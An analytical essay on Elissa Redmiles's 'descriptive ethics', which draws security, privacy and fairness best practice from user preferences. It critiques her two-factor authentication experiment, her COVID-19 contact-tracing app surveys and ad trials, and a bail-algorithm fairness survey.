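# Elissa Redmiles's case for descriptive ethics in technology: learning best practice from the people affected

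## The argument for learning best practice from users

The specialists who build or regulate computer systems usually decide for everyone else which security steps a login requires, what data an app may collect, and which facts about a person an algorithm may use. Some researchers think these specialists should start from evidence about what the people affected want and do. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who studies how people make decisions about security, privacy and online safety, argues for this approach, which she calls "descriptive ethics". Her interest in it goes back to the start of her doctorate, according to MIT Technology Review's profile *Elissa Redmiles* (2025). Many of the studies she read then shared a "paternalistic assumption" that people did not understand security risks, so experts would have to educate them or decide for them.

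In *Learning from the People*, the slides of a 2020 talk, Redmiles calls an approach normative when experts prescribe best practices, and descriptive when researchers learn what non-experts prefer or do and infer best practices from that. She presents the contrast as "a classic tension in moral philosophy".

Philosophers would recognise the words "normative" and "descriptive" but not quite the contrast Redmiles draws between them. In moral philosophy, a normative judgement is any judgement about what ought to be done, and nobody needs expertise to make one. Descriptive ethics is the empirical study of what people value and how they act. An anthropologist who finds that a village approves of revenge killing has not recommended it. Redmiles adds a step by inferring best practice from such findings. This is clearest in a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, according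 to which moral philosophy introduced descriptive ethics, which "determines best practices by learning directly from the user". Philosophers did introduce the term, but the part about determining best practices is Redmiles's own.

Redmiles has given the argument in several versions. Microsoft Research's project page, *Descriptive Ethics for COVID19 Apps* (2020), dates from May of that year. Her contact-tracing version of *Learning from the People* (2020), about phone apps that warn people who have been near an infected person, followed in October. Later that month she gave an online lecture on security, machine learning and virtual reality, whose abstract is HIIT's *Learning from the People* (2020). The subtitle of her seminar at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods (2021) left out security and machine learning and referred instead to solutions to "aligning technology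 with human values". CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hosted the original version in 2022. Redmiles still used the framework and credited it to moral philosophy in *Learning from the People to Communicate About PETS*, a talk at the IMPACT Conference (2025) on how to explain data-protection technology to the public.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument of the 2020 slides runs like this:

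1. Decisions about computational systems trade a benefit (security, the accuracy of a classifier, a gain for science) against costs to people, namely risk, unfairness and burden.
2. Experts normally decide where to strike that trade-off.
3. Experts do not always agree with one another about it.
4. Users may want to strike it somewhere else.
5. Researchers can find out what users want, by observing their choices, by asking them, or by making the decision together with them.
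6. So what users want should inform the decision.

The last line is a reconstruction. Redmiles instead asks whether descriptive approaches can work in computational decision-making, and answers with three case studies. They are about prompts to switch on two-factor authentication (2FA, logging in with a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone), the information about a defendant that a bail algorithm may use, and a code of ethics for virtual reality developers.

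Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. The slides illustrate them with a graph of benefit against cost, on which the experts' decision and the user's preference sit in different places. The graph does not separate questions of fact from questions of worth, and the argument needs that distinction. How often a second login step stops an attacker and how many seconds it takes are questions of fact. How many seconds the protection is worth is a question on which experts have no special standing, and a cryptographer is not specially qualified to decide what a nurse should put up with to read her email. Premises 3 and 4 support the conclusion only to the extent that people disagree about worth, because polling users will not settle a factual disagreement between experts, such as how well text-message codes work.

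Redmiles herself attaches conditions to premise 5. Observing people and asking them questions both require their choices to be consistent, because researchers cannot infer a practice from choices that follow no pattern. Co-design, in which the people who will live with a system help to write its rules, requires either a very large number of users or users whom the organisers expect to make "good" choices. The quotation marks are hers, and they are apt, because someone has to decide what a good choice looks like before recruitment starts.

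Redmiles still sees a role for experts. Near the end of the talk, under the slide heading "Descriptive vs. Normative: always a balance", she lists the normative judgement left over in each case study. For security prompts, experts still judge how effective a protection is. For the bail algorithm, they judge the properties of each feature (a piece of information about a person that the system uses to make a prediction), such as whether it is reliable. For virtual reality, the researchers decided whom to include. Redmiles expects that computers will some day work out the effectiveness of protections and the properties of features, but she makes no such forecast for the choice of participants.

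The difference makes sense if "normative" is used in its ordinary philosophical sense. The effectiveness of a login step is a factual matter, so one can imagine a computer calculating it. Redmiles calls the judgement of effectiveness normative because an expert makes it. Whose opinion should count is a normative question by any definition, and it can't be settled with more computing power.

Her list also looks too short. In the security case, she proposes an optimisation that uses a model of user behaviour to choose the messages and resources that maximise a company's profit. She adds constraints called effort equity and risk equity, which keep effort and risk from varying too much between users. Neither the profit goal nor the equity constraints come from the behavioural data. The same data could have been used to minimise users' total effort or to protect the worst-off first. Similarly,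 in the contact-tracing talk, Redmiles had already set the goal of increasing adoption of the apps before she asked people what would get them to install one.

### What the thesis adds, and what it does not

In her doctoral thesis, *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, Redmiles (2019) asked where people learn to protect themselves online and how good the teaching is. People sometimes credit the thesis with the argument for learning best practice from users, an understandable mistake because the thesis is about the failings of expert advice. No chapter or section heading mentions descriptive ethics, and she proposes a different remedy at the end.

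Redmiles collected 1,264 documents on online security, partly through search queries that crowdworkers wrote and partly from websites that security experts and librarians recommended. She and a colleague extracted 374 distinct pieces of advice from the 614 documents that contained any, such as "use unique passwords" and "turn off Bluetooth". Then 41 security experts, nearly all practitioners and three of them academics, rated the advice, three to each piece. For 89% of the pieces, a majority of the raters called the advice accurate, meaning that a typical user who followed it would be safer. The experts placed 143 pieces, nearly 40%, among the top five things they would recommend.

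143 pieces of advice cannot all be in anyone's top five. The survey's design may explain some of this, since the experts rated each piece separately and didn't have to choose between them. Redmiles attributes the problem to unfalsifiability. Without data on which practices prevent break-ins, nobody can show that a piece of advice is useless, so advice accumulates.

These findings do little to support premise 3 of the argument in the talks, because the experts mostly agreed with one another. All three raters said "accurate" on two thirds of the advice, and they gave three different verdicts on only eight pieces. They agreed too easily, and they could agree on the wrong thing. All three judged it harmful to tell people to change a password only if someone has compromised it, although, as Redmiles points out, the latest guidance from the US standards institute NIST had already overturned the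 older advice.

Premise 4 has better support. When a sample of nearly 300 American internet users rated the same advice, their priorities correlated only weakly with the experts' (a rank correlation of 0.175, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Users' reported behavior matched their own priorities much more closely than it matched the experts'.

But the users were worse at setting priorities. They put 250 of the 374 pieces of advice in their top five, and 51 of them in first place. Their answers were therefore less useful than the experts' for learning which practices are best, and Redmiles does not recommend deferring to them. She asks for studies that compare how different practices affect the rate at which attackers compromise accounts and devices, so that advisers can keep the few that matter and drop the rest. Advisers would then fit the remaining recommendations to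 the threats a person faces and the effort they can spare. In the thesis, as in the talks, Redmiles wants data to replace expert opinion. But the data she asks for in the thesis would measure outcomes, and could contradict users as easily as experts.

### From what people prefer to what is best

Suppose all five premises hold, and researchers run a flawless survey and find that most users would rather skip the second login step than spend ten seconds on it. Does it follow that best practice is to leave the step out?

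David Hume complained in his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Getting from "most users prefer to skip the step" to "companies should let them skip it" requires a further premise, such as "the practice that most users prefer is the best one", which is itself normative. A second survey cannot supply that premise. If four people in five agreed that majority preference should decide such things, this would be one more fact about what people think, and it would not establish that majority preference should decide them.

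Once stated, the missing premise also looks doubtful. Preferences can rest on false beliefs. The thesis includes 40 pieces of advice that most of the expert raters thought useless or harmful, or on which they reached no consensus. For 11 of these, all three ordinary users who rated the advice said they followed it. A majority can also prefer an arrangement whose burdens fall on someone else, which is an obvious worry when the public gives its view on bail. And people's choices may reflect a lack of options. MIT Technology Review reports that when Redmiles asked sex workers in Europe, they told her they could not move to encrypted apps because their clients did not want to. An observer who knew only which app they used would wrongly infer that they preferred unencrypted chat.

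Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) raise a different difficulty in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*. They argue for a "normative" definition of fairness, in which what counts as fair develops within particular communities and contexts, and disagreement about it is a normal part of democratic life. They mean almost the opposite of experts prescribing what is fair, and they reject the old idea that fairness is a fixed property that a privileged few can derive from divine or rational principle. In their view, a machine learning system can be fair only if its makers justify their chosen notion of fairness for the context at hand, and only if the people who use the system or are subject to its decisions have a channel for assent or dissent.

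An engineer who writes a private notion of fairness into a model fails this test, and a survey alone does not pass it either. A finding that 70% of respondents consider something fair does not by itself justify it, and a questionnaire gives nobody a way to contest the system once it is running. Whether people accept a practice also depends on context. Researchers had published peer-reviewed work on predicting mental health from social media posts, and Skirpan and Gorelick note that this seemed to be accepted. Then it emerged that Facebook was classifying teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless", and its users were angry. A survey question about the technique in general would probably have missed what angered them. Skirpan and Gorelick would also first ask whether it is fair to build a given system at all, a question that a survey about which features a bail algorithm may use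 leaves out.

Hume's objection applies to any attempt to derive best practice from people's preferences. Skirpan and Gorelick were writing about research on fair machine learning in general, three years before Redmiles's talks. They objected mostly that engineers had settled on statistical criteria without talking to the communities they meant to protect. Only the points about the profit goal, the equity constraints and the aim of raising adoption are specific to her talks.

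Dull, Ntavelou Baum and Hughes take the same step from anthropology. *Where Can We Find an Ethics for Scale?*, their 2020 conference paper from the consultancy ReD Associates, proposes a "grounded ethics". They think normative ethics has given technology companies inconsistent advice, and cite a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which no single principle appeared in all. They also think it misses context. Many people in ReD's studies hardly minded a company holding their home address, but were furious at a dubious beep from an Amazon Echo during a private political conversation. Dull and colleagues would look for what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called moral facts, the rules that become visible when a community punishes someone for breaking them. Redmiles mostly counts choices and survey answers, whereas they would study individuals in the middle of a moral conflict, which should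 capture more context but make the findings much harder to aggregate. Their method doesn't close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" either, since a punishment shows what a society condemns but not whether it should. They do warn against a cruder way of inferring "ought" from "is", which they call "market fundamentalism" and define as taking continued use of a product as proof that it is morally acceptable. But much of their aim is to help companies predict what will anger the public, which doesn't require an "ought".

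Some of Redmiles's work avoids this problem in a similar way. Microsoft Research's *Descriptive Ethics for COVID19 Apps* notes that people in democratic societies can choose whether to install a contact-tracing app, and an app can't protect anyone if nobody installs it. So if the goal is to slow an epidemic, what people will accept affects which means will work. In her contact-tracing slides, Redmiles describes the task as finding "ideal / acceptable functionality". A survey can help find what is acceptable to the people surveyed, but showing that it is ideal again requires the missing premise. The argument from adoption also applies only where people can refuse a technology, and defendants can't refuse a bail algorithm.

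In the harder cases, the best defence is the more modest claim that users' preferences are evidence of best practice. If best practice is practice that leaves users better off, then the burden on them counts, and they know more about that burden than anyone else does. In her thesis, Redmiles cites the security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that following all security advice would be irrational, because the time it takes would far outweigh the risk it removes. In her own survey, among people who had turned down advice on antivirus software, updates or 2FA, the most common reason was inconvenience. An expert who treats that answer as ignorance is ignoring evidence about the burden. This defence still needs the normative premise that users' welfare matters, but hardly anyone would reject it. Its weakness is that best practice also depends on how effective the advice is, which users seem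 badly placed to judge, since they put 250 pieces of advice in their top five.

One can also defend the inference on grounds of legitimacy. Even a wise decision can wrong the people it binds if nobody consulted them. Skirpan and Gorelick's position supports this defence, because they make the assent or dissent of affected people a condition of fairness. On this view, surveys matter even when the public is mistaken. The case is strongest where people disagree about the goal. Skirpan and Gorelick contrast finding tumours in radiology images, where almost everyone wants the same thing from the machine, with predicting whether a convicted person will offend again, where people want different things. But this defence does not make a survey a form of consent, because respondents drawn from the general public may never face the system in question and have no power to stop it.

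Redmiles's own position, going by the "balance" slide, is more modest than either, since it treats preferences as one input among several. Her abstracts are inconsistent on this. In the one from HIIT, researchers infer best practice from people's preferences "rather than using" the experts' determinations, which sounds like replacement. In the one from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, they do so "instead of exclusively relying on" experts, which leaves experts a role. The modest reading is the one worth defending. Hume's objection does not apply to it, because someone still has to make a normative judgement. But it gives no way to weigh users' preferences against experts' when the two still conflict after both groups have been consulted, and that conflict is what prompted the argument. The nearest thing to a rule in the Redmiles slides is a division of labour from the bail study,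 in which the public's answers determine how a feature's properties affect its fairness, and judges or other experts decide which properties a given feature has. That works if facts and values can be separated cleanly, but one of the listed properties, "relevant", involves both.

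## Measuring what people want for their own security and privacy

Researchers who want to use people's preferences as evidence can watch what people do when the decision has consequences for them (observed choice) or ask what they would do (stated preference). Redmiles watched people make decisions about login protection in an experiment with real money. She relied mostly on surveys to study COVID-19 apps, few of which were available to install when she began.

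### A bank account with a known risk

Security researchers have two common explanations for why people skip security measures. Herley argues that the burden of the measures outweighs their benefit. The other explanation is that people neither understand nor care about the risk and will choose "dancing pigs" over security every time. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) looked for an explanation between these two. They recruited 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each of them an account on a website that worked like a bank's.

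Some participants started with $5 and would lose it if they failed to log in every day. Others started with $1 and earned another dollar with each daily login, up to $5. The site displayed the chance of a hack (1%, 20% or 50%) and offered 2FA, which would stop either 50% or 90% of hacks. Anyone who accepted had to type in a code from a text message at each login. Every evening a script used random numbers to decide which accounts were hacked, and emptied them. Participants knew that the hackers were simulated, but the money was real, and after five days they kept whatever was left. In total, 125 people finished the first round, and 107 of them finished a second with newly drawn conditions.

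A sample screen in Redmiles's 2020 slides shows $5 at stake, a 20% risk and 90% protection. Without 2FA, the expected loss is $1.00. With 2FA, the risk falls to 2% and the expected loss to $0.10, so the protection is worth 90 cents. 2FA also takes time, which the researchers valued at $4.97 an hour, their estimate of a crowdworker's wage. Their weekly totals imply about six and a half cents for setting up 2FA and four cents for each login, or roughly 26 cents over five days, so 2FA is worth using. (The conditions listed in the 2018 paper pair the 20% risk with 50% protection, which is worth only 50 cents.) At a 1% risk and 50% protection, 2FA saves two and a half cents, which is less than the value of the time it takes.

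Participants read on the screen that 20% of users would have their accounts hacked "over the course of the year", but the researchers applied the whole 20% to a five-day game in their calculation. A participant who took the sentence literally would have put the risk during the game at about 0.3% and sensibly declined.

In the slides, 52% of participants enabled 2FA; in the paper, 51% did so in the first round and 56% in the second. But Redmiles was mainly looking for consistency, which her method requires. In the slides, the stated risks and how participants got their money explain 9% of the variation in second-round choices. Adding the time taken to log in raises this to 26%, and adding each person's first-round choice raises it to 61%. Redmiles concludes that users are boundedly rational, meaning that they weigh costs and benefits consistently within limits of time, skill and information.

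The paper adds the same factors in a different order: the first-round choice explains 35% by itself, adding the time required raises the figure to 52%, and adding risk raises it to 61%. Both orders are correct, but the paper's makes it clearer that people mostly did what they had done before. Someone who repeats a choice may have a settled preference or may not have thought about it again, and a model can predict the choice equally well in either case.

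Redmiles and colleagues also checked whether each choice to accept or decline protection was right given its cost. In the first round, 48% of choices were right, and in the second, 58%. Choosing at random would have got about half right. In the first round, people did better at the highest risk (63%) than at the lowest (33%). At the lowest risk, the right answer was always to decline, so about two thirds of those participants accepted protection that cost more than it saved. That is slightly more than the share who accepted it at the highest risk, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' regression, where a higher stated risk made people more likely to accept. Accepting too much protection also doesn't fit the dancing-pigs story well, since the user in that story is careless about security.

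Participants who began with the $5 had 2.3 times the odds of accepting 2FA. The researchers attribute this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Some of the difference may reflect good sense, because those who had to earn their money had less to lose in the first days. Any remaining difference means that the same person wants different amounts of protection depending on how the bank introduces the account, and the data don't show which preference should become best practice.

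### Deciding who gets which prompt

Redmiles and colleagues concluded that companies should stop pressing every user to adopt every security measure. They imagined Mechanical Turk offering 2FA to its workers, a quarter of whom had a 20% yearly risk of being hacked and the rest 1%. Requiring everyone to use it would lose $126 a week per 1,000 workers, because the time spent would cost more than the protection saved. If only the workers who stood to gain used it, the result would be a $96 gain. The researchers call their inputs fairly arbitrary, so the example illustrates how universal 2FA could be wasteful but isn't evidence that it is.

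The profit-maximising optimisation in Redmiles's 2020 slides takes this idea further. From observed behaviour, the company estimates how each user would respond to each possible message or resource, such as extra help with logging in. A second model converts the predicted behaviour, along with the protection it provides and its cost, into profit. Without constraints, the optimisation would direct help to wherever it is most profitable. The effort-equity and risk-equity constraints counter this by limiting the variance in effort and risk across users.

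Low variance is an odd goal, since a company could achieve it by slowing login for the fastest users. The slides also name linear programming as the method, but variance is not linear, so the company would need a substitute, such as a cap on the gap between any two users. Someone would then have to decide how large a gap is tolerable.

A more basic objection is that a refusal may reflect a constraint rather than a preference, as it did for the sex workers whose clients would not use encrypted apps. A man who turns down 2FA because the codes expire before he can type them in may still want his savings protected. If the company bases "best practice" on his refusal, it will leave him exposed because of a flaw in its own login page.

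Redmiles has a decent reply, because the model separates ability from valuation. People who were slow to log in during the first round were less likely to accept 2FA in the second, and the slides present such differences in ability as a reason to allocate resources. A designer who sees that slowness is behind a refusal should fix the login step. But this only works for constraints that somebody has measured. The experiment recorded how long logins took, so it would have missed a constraint such as sharing a phone with a relative. The objection also applies more strongly to the 2018 proposal for personalised recommendations than to the optimisation, because the proposal takes each user's time cost as given. A slow user would get the advice that 2FA isn't worth it for her. And since the cost is time multiplied by wage, if two people had equal savings and equal speed, the lower-paid one would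 get the advice to spend more time on security.

### What people wanted from a contact-tracing app

In the spring of 2020, experts on contact-tracing apps were arguing mostly about privacy. Redmiles (2020) argued in *User Concerns & Tradeoffs in Technology-Facilitated Contact Tracing* that this focus was too narrow. That June she surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 20% volunteered privacy or surveillance as a reason for being undecided or unwilling to install an app. Only 12% brought up the burden on their phone or said they didn't use apps. But people do not always volunteer what matters to them. When she asked everyone directly, 66% said a noticeable effect on battery life would put them off, and 62% said the same about mobile data use.

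Ayalon, Turjeman and Redmiles (2023) compared such concerns in *Exploring Privacy and Incentives Considerations in Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* using conjoint analysis, a method from market research. In June and July 2020 they showed 1,521 Americans pairs of imaginary apps that differed in seven attributes, and asked them to pick one or neither. They used these choices to estimate how much each version of an attribute added to an app's appeal. They then calculated each attribute's importance as the difference in appeal between its best and worst versions, divided by the sum of those differences for all seven attributes.

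Redmiles presented the results in her October 2020 talk on contact tracing. Accuracy and privacy each accounted for 29% of the average person's intention to install the app, mobile data use for 16%, its benefits for 14% and battery life for 11%.

Accuracy, a single attribute, ties with privacy only because the privacy figure adds up three: what information might leak (12%), where the app stores its data (9%) and whether it collects locations or contacts (7%). Battery and mobile data together come to 27%. The weights also depend on the options the researchers offered, as Ayalon and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy ranged widely, from detecting 50 exposures in 100 to detecting 99. But every app might leak something, whether where respondents had been, whom they had been near, that they had been exposed or that they were infected. So the 12% reflects how much people preferred one leak to another,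 and the survey could not measure what they would give up to have none.

In the talk, Redmiles also reported that Democrats cared more about accuracy and Republicans more about privacy. She said younger adults put more weight on benefits and accuracy, while older adults put more on privacy and the burden on their phones. Neither age nor party had a significant effect in the 2023 paper, which pools all the respondents and leaves benefits and incentives out of the comparison. The clearest difference there was between people who always picked one of the apps, who gave accuracy 41% of the remaining weight, and people who sometimes picked neither, who gave it 29% and cared more about privacy and costs.

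Developers need to know how accurate an app has to be. In *How good is good enough for COVID19 apps?*, Kaptchuk, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), including Redmiles, asked 3,826 crowdworkers. They describe their approach as descriptive ethics. Each crowdworker read about an app with a stated performance, for example one that would catch a given number of exposures out of 100 when public health workers would catch one. Redmiles summarised the answers as a target of detecting at least 50% of exposures with fewer than 10% false alarms.

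A majority of respondents said they would install an app that detected half of their exposures. But the researchers chose a majority as the threshold for "good enough", and an epidemiologist might have chosen a different one, worrying that people would be falsely reassured when the app missed the other half. In a smaller survey of 789 people who matched the US population on age, gender, income and race, Kaptchuk and colleagues found that the public shared some of that worry, since missed exposures put people off more than false alarms or possible privacy leaks did.

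Redmiles uses these studies to support a general claim in *The Need for Respectful Technologies* (2022). She calls a technology respectful if it meets users' expectations about how it will use their data and affect their lives. It offers a benefit that people can count on, in return for an amount of privacy, money and effort that they consider appropriate. Developers of COVID-19 apps protected privacy but did not at first measure how well the apps worked or what they cost to run, and did not tell the public about either. Redmiles blames this for the apps' low uptake.

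That explanation is plausible, but none of her studies tested it by comparing apps whose makers published such figures with those whose makers did not. The chapter also uses the age differences from the talk to argue that a narrow focus on privacy would serve some groups poorly, but the later paper gives that argument little support. The chapter's practical advice is sounder. Redmiles wants developers to measure efficacy and cost directly, and to ask potential users about the burdens that only they can report. This roughly separates questions of fact from questions of worth. People who are used to bad treatment expect little, so expectations are a less reliable standard for respect.

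### What people say and what they do

In *Asking for a Friend*, Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared survey answers with behaviour to test how far security surveys can be trusted. Redmiles included the comparison in her thesis. They took 11 messages prompting people to update programs such as Flash and Firefox, and found 517,932 records of computers that had installed those updates. Then they showed the same messages to 2,092 survey respondents and asked how soon they would update.

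People said they would install the update within a week. When asked what they would recommend to a friend, respondents said to install it immediately. The logs show that most users took a few weeks. Even this understates the delay, because the researchers excluded computers that never installed the update.

Redmiles and colleagues consider these errors manageable, because a researcher who knows that people exaggerate in a consistent direction can adjust for it. They found no such consistent pattern for details of the messages, such as length or a mention of having to restart. Respondents may not have read closely, or may not know what influences them. Either way, a company that wants to customise its prompts, as in Redmiles's optimisation, can't rely on a survey to choose the words.

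Intentions to install an app look even less reliable. Around 88% of the people in the conjoint study picked an app at least once. Ayalon and colleagues report that about a month after launch, 38% of people in Iceland had installed their country's app, 24% in Australia, 19% in Germany, 12% in Italy and 3% in France. The comparison is rough, since the respondents were American and had to pick a hypothetical app only once in a few tries to be counted. Kaptchuk and colleagues had warned against treating their own percentages as forecasts of adoption. In the October 2020 talk, however, Redmiles asked whether developers could use such surveys to judge when intent was high enough to release an app.

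Payment is a harder case because the survey may have missed its effect altogether. Offering gift cards or free healthcare changed which app people picked but not how many refused them all, and Redmiles told her audience that paying people would not raise adoption. Two field experiments in Germany found that payments of one to ten euros did raise it. Ayalon and colleagues suggest that money stands out more when people haven't just read a list of the app's risks. If so, the survey may be a better guide than the field experiments to what informed people want, but a worse one to what they will do. Descriptive ethics draws on both preferences and behaviour, so it needs a way to choose between them when they differ.

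### Learning from people or persuading them

Because of the trouble with wording, a field experiment was the natural next step. *Field Evidence of the Effects of Privacy, Data Transparency, and Pro-social Appeals* (Dooley, Turjeman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that a team including Redmiles ran in February 2021, working with the state of Louisiana to advertise its app, CovidDefense. The team tested 14 versions of an online advertisement, which Google displayed about seven million times. Half of the versions began "Reduce COVID infections" and half "Get notified of COVID exposure". Some added a reassurance about privacy, and some of those also disclosed that the app used information about whom the user had been near.

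The appeal to the common good did better, with clicks on 0.458% of displays against 0.341%. Adding a privacy reassurance to that appeal increased clicks further. Adding the disclosure about data reduced the odds of a click by about 9%, although the same sentence slightly increased clicks on the ads about personal notification. These results have an advantage over the surveys because they record choices by people who did not know they were in a study. But a click is a small commitment, and the researchers could not see who went on to install the app.

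A health department could conclude from these results that some people become less willing to adopt the app once they know what it collects, and respect that preference. It could instead delete the sentence that tells them what the app collects. The data are equally useful for either purpose, but deletion better fits the project's stated goal. Redmiles subtitled her October 2020 talk "Responsibly Encouraging Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps", and one slide reads, "Let's get potential users to tell us how to get them to adopt". By then, Redmiles reported, officials in Israel, Louisiana and elsewhere were already using the survey results in their marketing.

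The goal also limited what researchers could learn from the Louisiana experiment. Dooley and colleagues write that they left out combinations of messages that might deter people because they thought adoption should be encouraged. As a result, the disclosure about data always appeared with a reassurance about privacy. Researchers who only wanted to learn what people thought of the data collection would have most wanted to test the disclosure without the reassurance.

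In their defence, Dooley and colleagues were advertising a real public health measure during an epidemic, and an ad that scared people off could have done harm. The appeal to the common good was also honest, since the main benefit of such an app does go to other people, and they suggest that it may have worked because it was true. They also write that the ethical duty to be open about privacy and data has to be balanced against how that openness affects different groups. Saarland Informatics Campus' *MPI-SWS research on COVID19 apps covered by the Linux Public Health Foundation* describes the experiment as guidance on advertising these tools effectively and ethically, but the click rates measure only how effective the ads were.

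Surveys can guide changes to a product as well as its marketing, and the approach looks most like learning when the product changes. Ayalon and colleagues recommend spending money on making apps work better rather than paying people to install them. But they also recommend stressing privacy and low phone costs to people who are hesitant. They found that people cared little about where an app stores its data, and they use this finding to decide which protections are worth marketing. An app maker could follow this marketing advice without improving the app.

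Redmiles's 2025 talk on explaining data-protection technology to the public raises the question again, because there the explanation is the only intervention. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to data or statistics so that the results reveal little about any one person. Most people can't check the mathematics, so their willingness to share data will depend heavily on how someone describes the technique. A researcher could judge a description by how many people then agree to share, or by how many can correctly say who could still learn what about them. A description that does well on the second measure might lead some people to refuse, which would count as a failure on the first.

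## Measuring what people think is fair in machine learning

The workers in the bank experiment decided how much of their own time to spend protecting their own money. In Redmiles's case study on bail, respondents judged how a court should treat somebody else, and a mistaken answer had no consequences for them. The best defence of using people's preferences in security is that users know their own burden better than any expert does, and that defence does not apply to the bail study. A survey about bail can show at most what the public considers right, and few members of the public have ever seen a bail hearing.

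### Ten facts about a defendant

Judges in several parts of the United States consult COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a long questionnaire to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to use each of ten features from the questionnaire in bail decisions. Of the respondents, 196 were experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, and a survey company recruited the other 380 to resemble the US population in gender, education and politics. For each feature, respondents saw a sample question and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that using that feature was fair.

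Nearly all the Mechanical Turk workers accepted the use of the current charge (95%) and the defendant's own criminal history (94%). They split almost evenly on personality, which COMPAS measures by asking defendants whether they can "sweet talk" people. Most objected to the use of the criminal history of family and friends (67%), the quality of the defendant's social life (70%) and the defendant's school record (71%). In all, a majority objected to five of the ten features. None of the ten records race or gender, so discrimination law did not stop COMPAS from using them.

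To explain these judgments, the researchers listed eight properties a feature might have. They took relevance and reliability from the rules on what evidence a court may hear, and volition from luck egalitarianism, the philosophical view that people should answer for their choices but not for their bad luck. Respondents rated every feature on all eight properties. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no answers, to half of the responses and tested it on the other half. The model used only a person's property ratings to predict whether that person would call a feature fair, and it was 88% accurate for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% accurate for the representative sample.

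A second regression, on both samples together, shows how much each property counted:

| Property | What respondents rated from 1 to 7 | Effect of one extra point on the odds of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Causing the outcome | The feature can cause a defendant to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Reliability | Someone can assess the information reliably | × 1.27 |
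| Volition | A person can change the feature by choice | × 1.18 |
| Caused by a sensitive group | Membership of a legally protected group can cause the feature | × 1.03 (not significant) |
| Privacy | The information is private | × 0.95 |
| Disparity in outcomes | Using the feature can harm legally protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Vicious cycle | Using the feature can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |

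Suppose Ann and Ben rate the criminal history of a defendant's family and friends. (Their ratings are invented, but the multipliers are from the study.) Ann gives the feature 2 for relevance and 3 for causing a breach of bail. She gives it 6 for vicious cycles, because jailing people for having friends with a record gives those friends one more friend with a record. Ben gives it 5 for relevance, 5 for causation and 4 for vicious cycles, and agrees with Ann about everything else. His three extra points for relevance multiply his odds of calling the feature fair by about 15, his higher rating for causation by another 1.7, and his lower rating for vicious cycles by another 1.4, so his odds are about 36 times Ann's. If Ann has a 10% chance of calling the feature fair, Ben has an 80% chance. The difference in relevance alone would give him a 63% chance.

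The 88% is a good result, though less impressive than it sounds. The researchers counted neutral ratings as "fair", so always predicting "fair" would have been right 57% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers. Predicting the majority's judgment of each feature would have been right about 72% of the time.

### Do people disagree about facts or about fairness?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues would say that Ann and Ben share a moral rule and disagree about the facts. Their respondents gave widely different answers about causes, especially about whether membership of a protected group causes a feature and whether using that feature would harm such groups. Yet a single formula predicted fairness verdicts from these ratings correctly at least 80% of the time for more than 85% of the Mechanical Turk workers. When the researchers applied it to the ratings of people whose answers had not been used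 to fit it, the predicted verdicts varied about as much as the real ones. The researchers therefore hope that better data will settle disagreements about a feature's properties, and that surveys will supply the rule for turning those properties into verdicts. Redmiles's division of labour between experts and the public rests on the same hope.

A formula can predict people's verdicts without being the rule they use to reach them. One person may think bail should depend only on how dangerous the defendant is, and another on what the defendant has chosen to do. Both will accept using the current charge and reject using a question about feeling left out, so the same formula fits them both. The formula was also least accurate on borderline cases, where a court would most need a rule. It got about a third wrong for ratings of 3 and 4, which fall on either side of the line between unfair and fair.

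The study's figures are also evidence against a fully shared rule. Even after the regression accounted for people's property ratings, the odds of calling a feature fair were 1.54 times as high in the representative sample as among Mechanical Turk workers. So two people could agree on every property of a feature and still disagree about whether it was fair.

The division of labour depends most on relevance. Raising a feature's volition rating from 1 to 7 multiplies the odds of "fair" by 2.7, barely more than one extra point of relevance does. If "relevant" means that a feature helps to predict reoffending, experts can measure it. But respondents read only that the information was "relevant for making this decision". Someone who thinks a court should not hold a man's brother against him may well answer that the brother is irrelevant. The relevance rating would then already include a moral judgment,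 which would explain why it predicts judgments of fairness so well. The researchers found that asking about fairness hardly changed the property ratings, but people can give a moral answer to the relevance question without being prompted.

Handing the ratings to experts would make this worse. A statistician would rate a defendant's age as highly relevant because it predicts reoffending well, and under the public's formula that high score would favour using age. Yet people tend to call using age unfair when researchers ask them directly. Leaving the ratings to experts works better for reliability and for whether a feature widens the gap between groups, because analysts can check both against past cases.

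Newer experiments test how facts affect judgments of fairness by changing what respondents know. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited mostly through university mailing lists and data science groups, about a system that detects cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on "Race B" was right 78% of the time. Participants rated a combined system that was 88% accurate for both groups, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the gap. They preferred equal accuracy when they saw no gap between the separately trained models, but when they saw one, they often thought it fairer to keep it, depending on what they believed had caused it.

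This supports the idea that people's beliefs about causes shape their judgments about fairness. It also shows the risk of adopting those judgments directly as best practice, because the system with 88% accuracy for everyone leaves no patient worse off than the one that keeps the gap.

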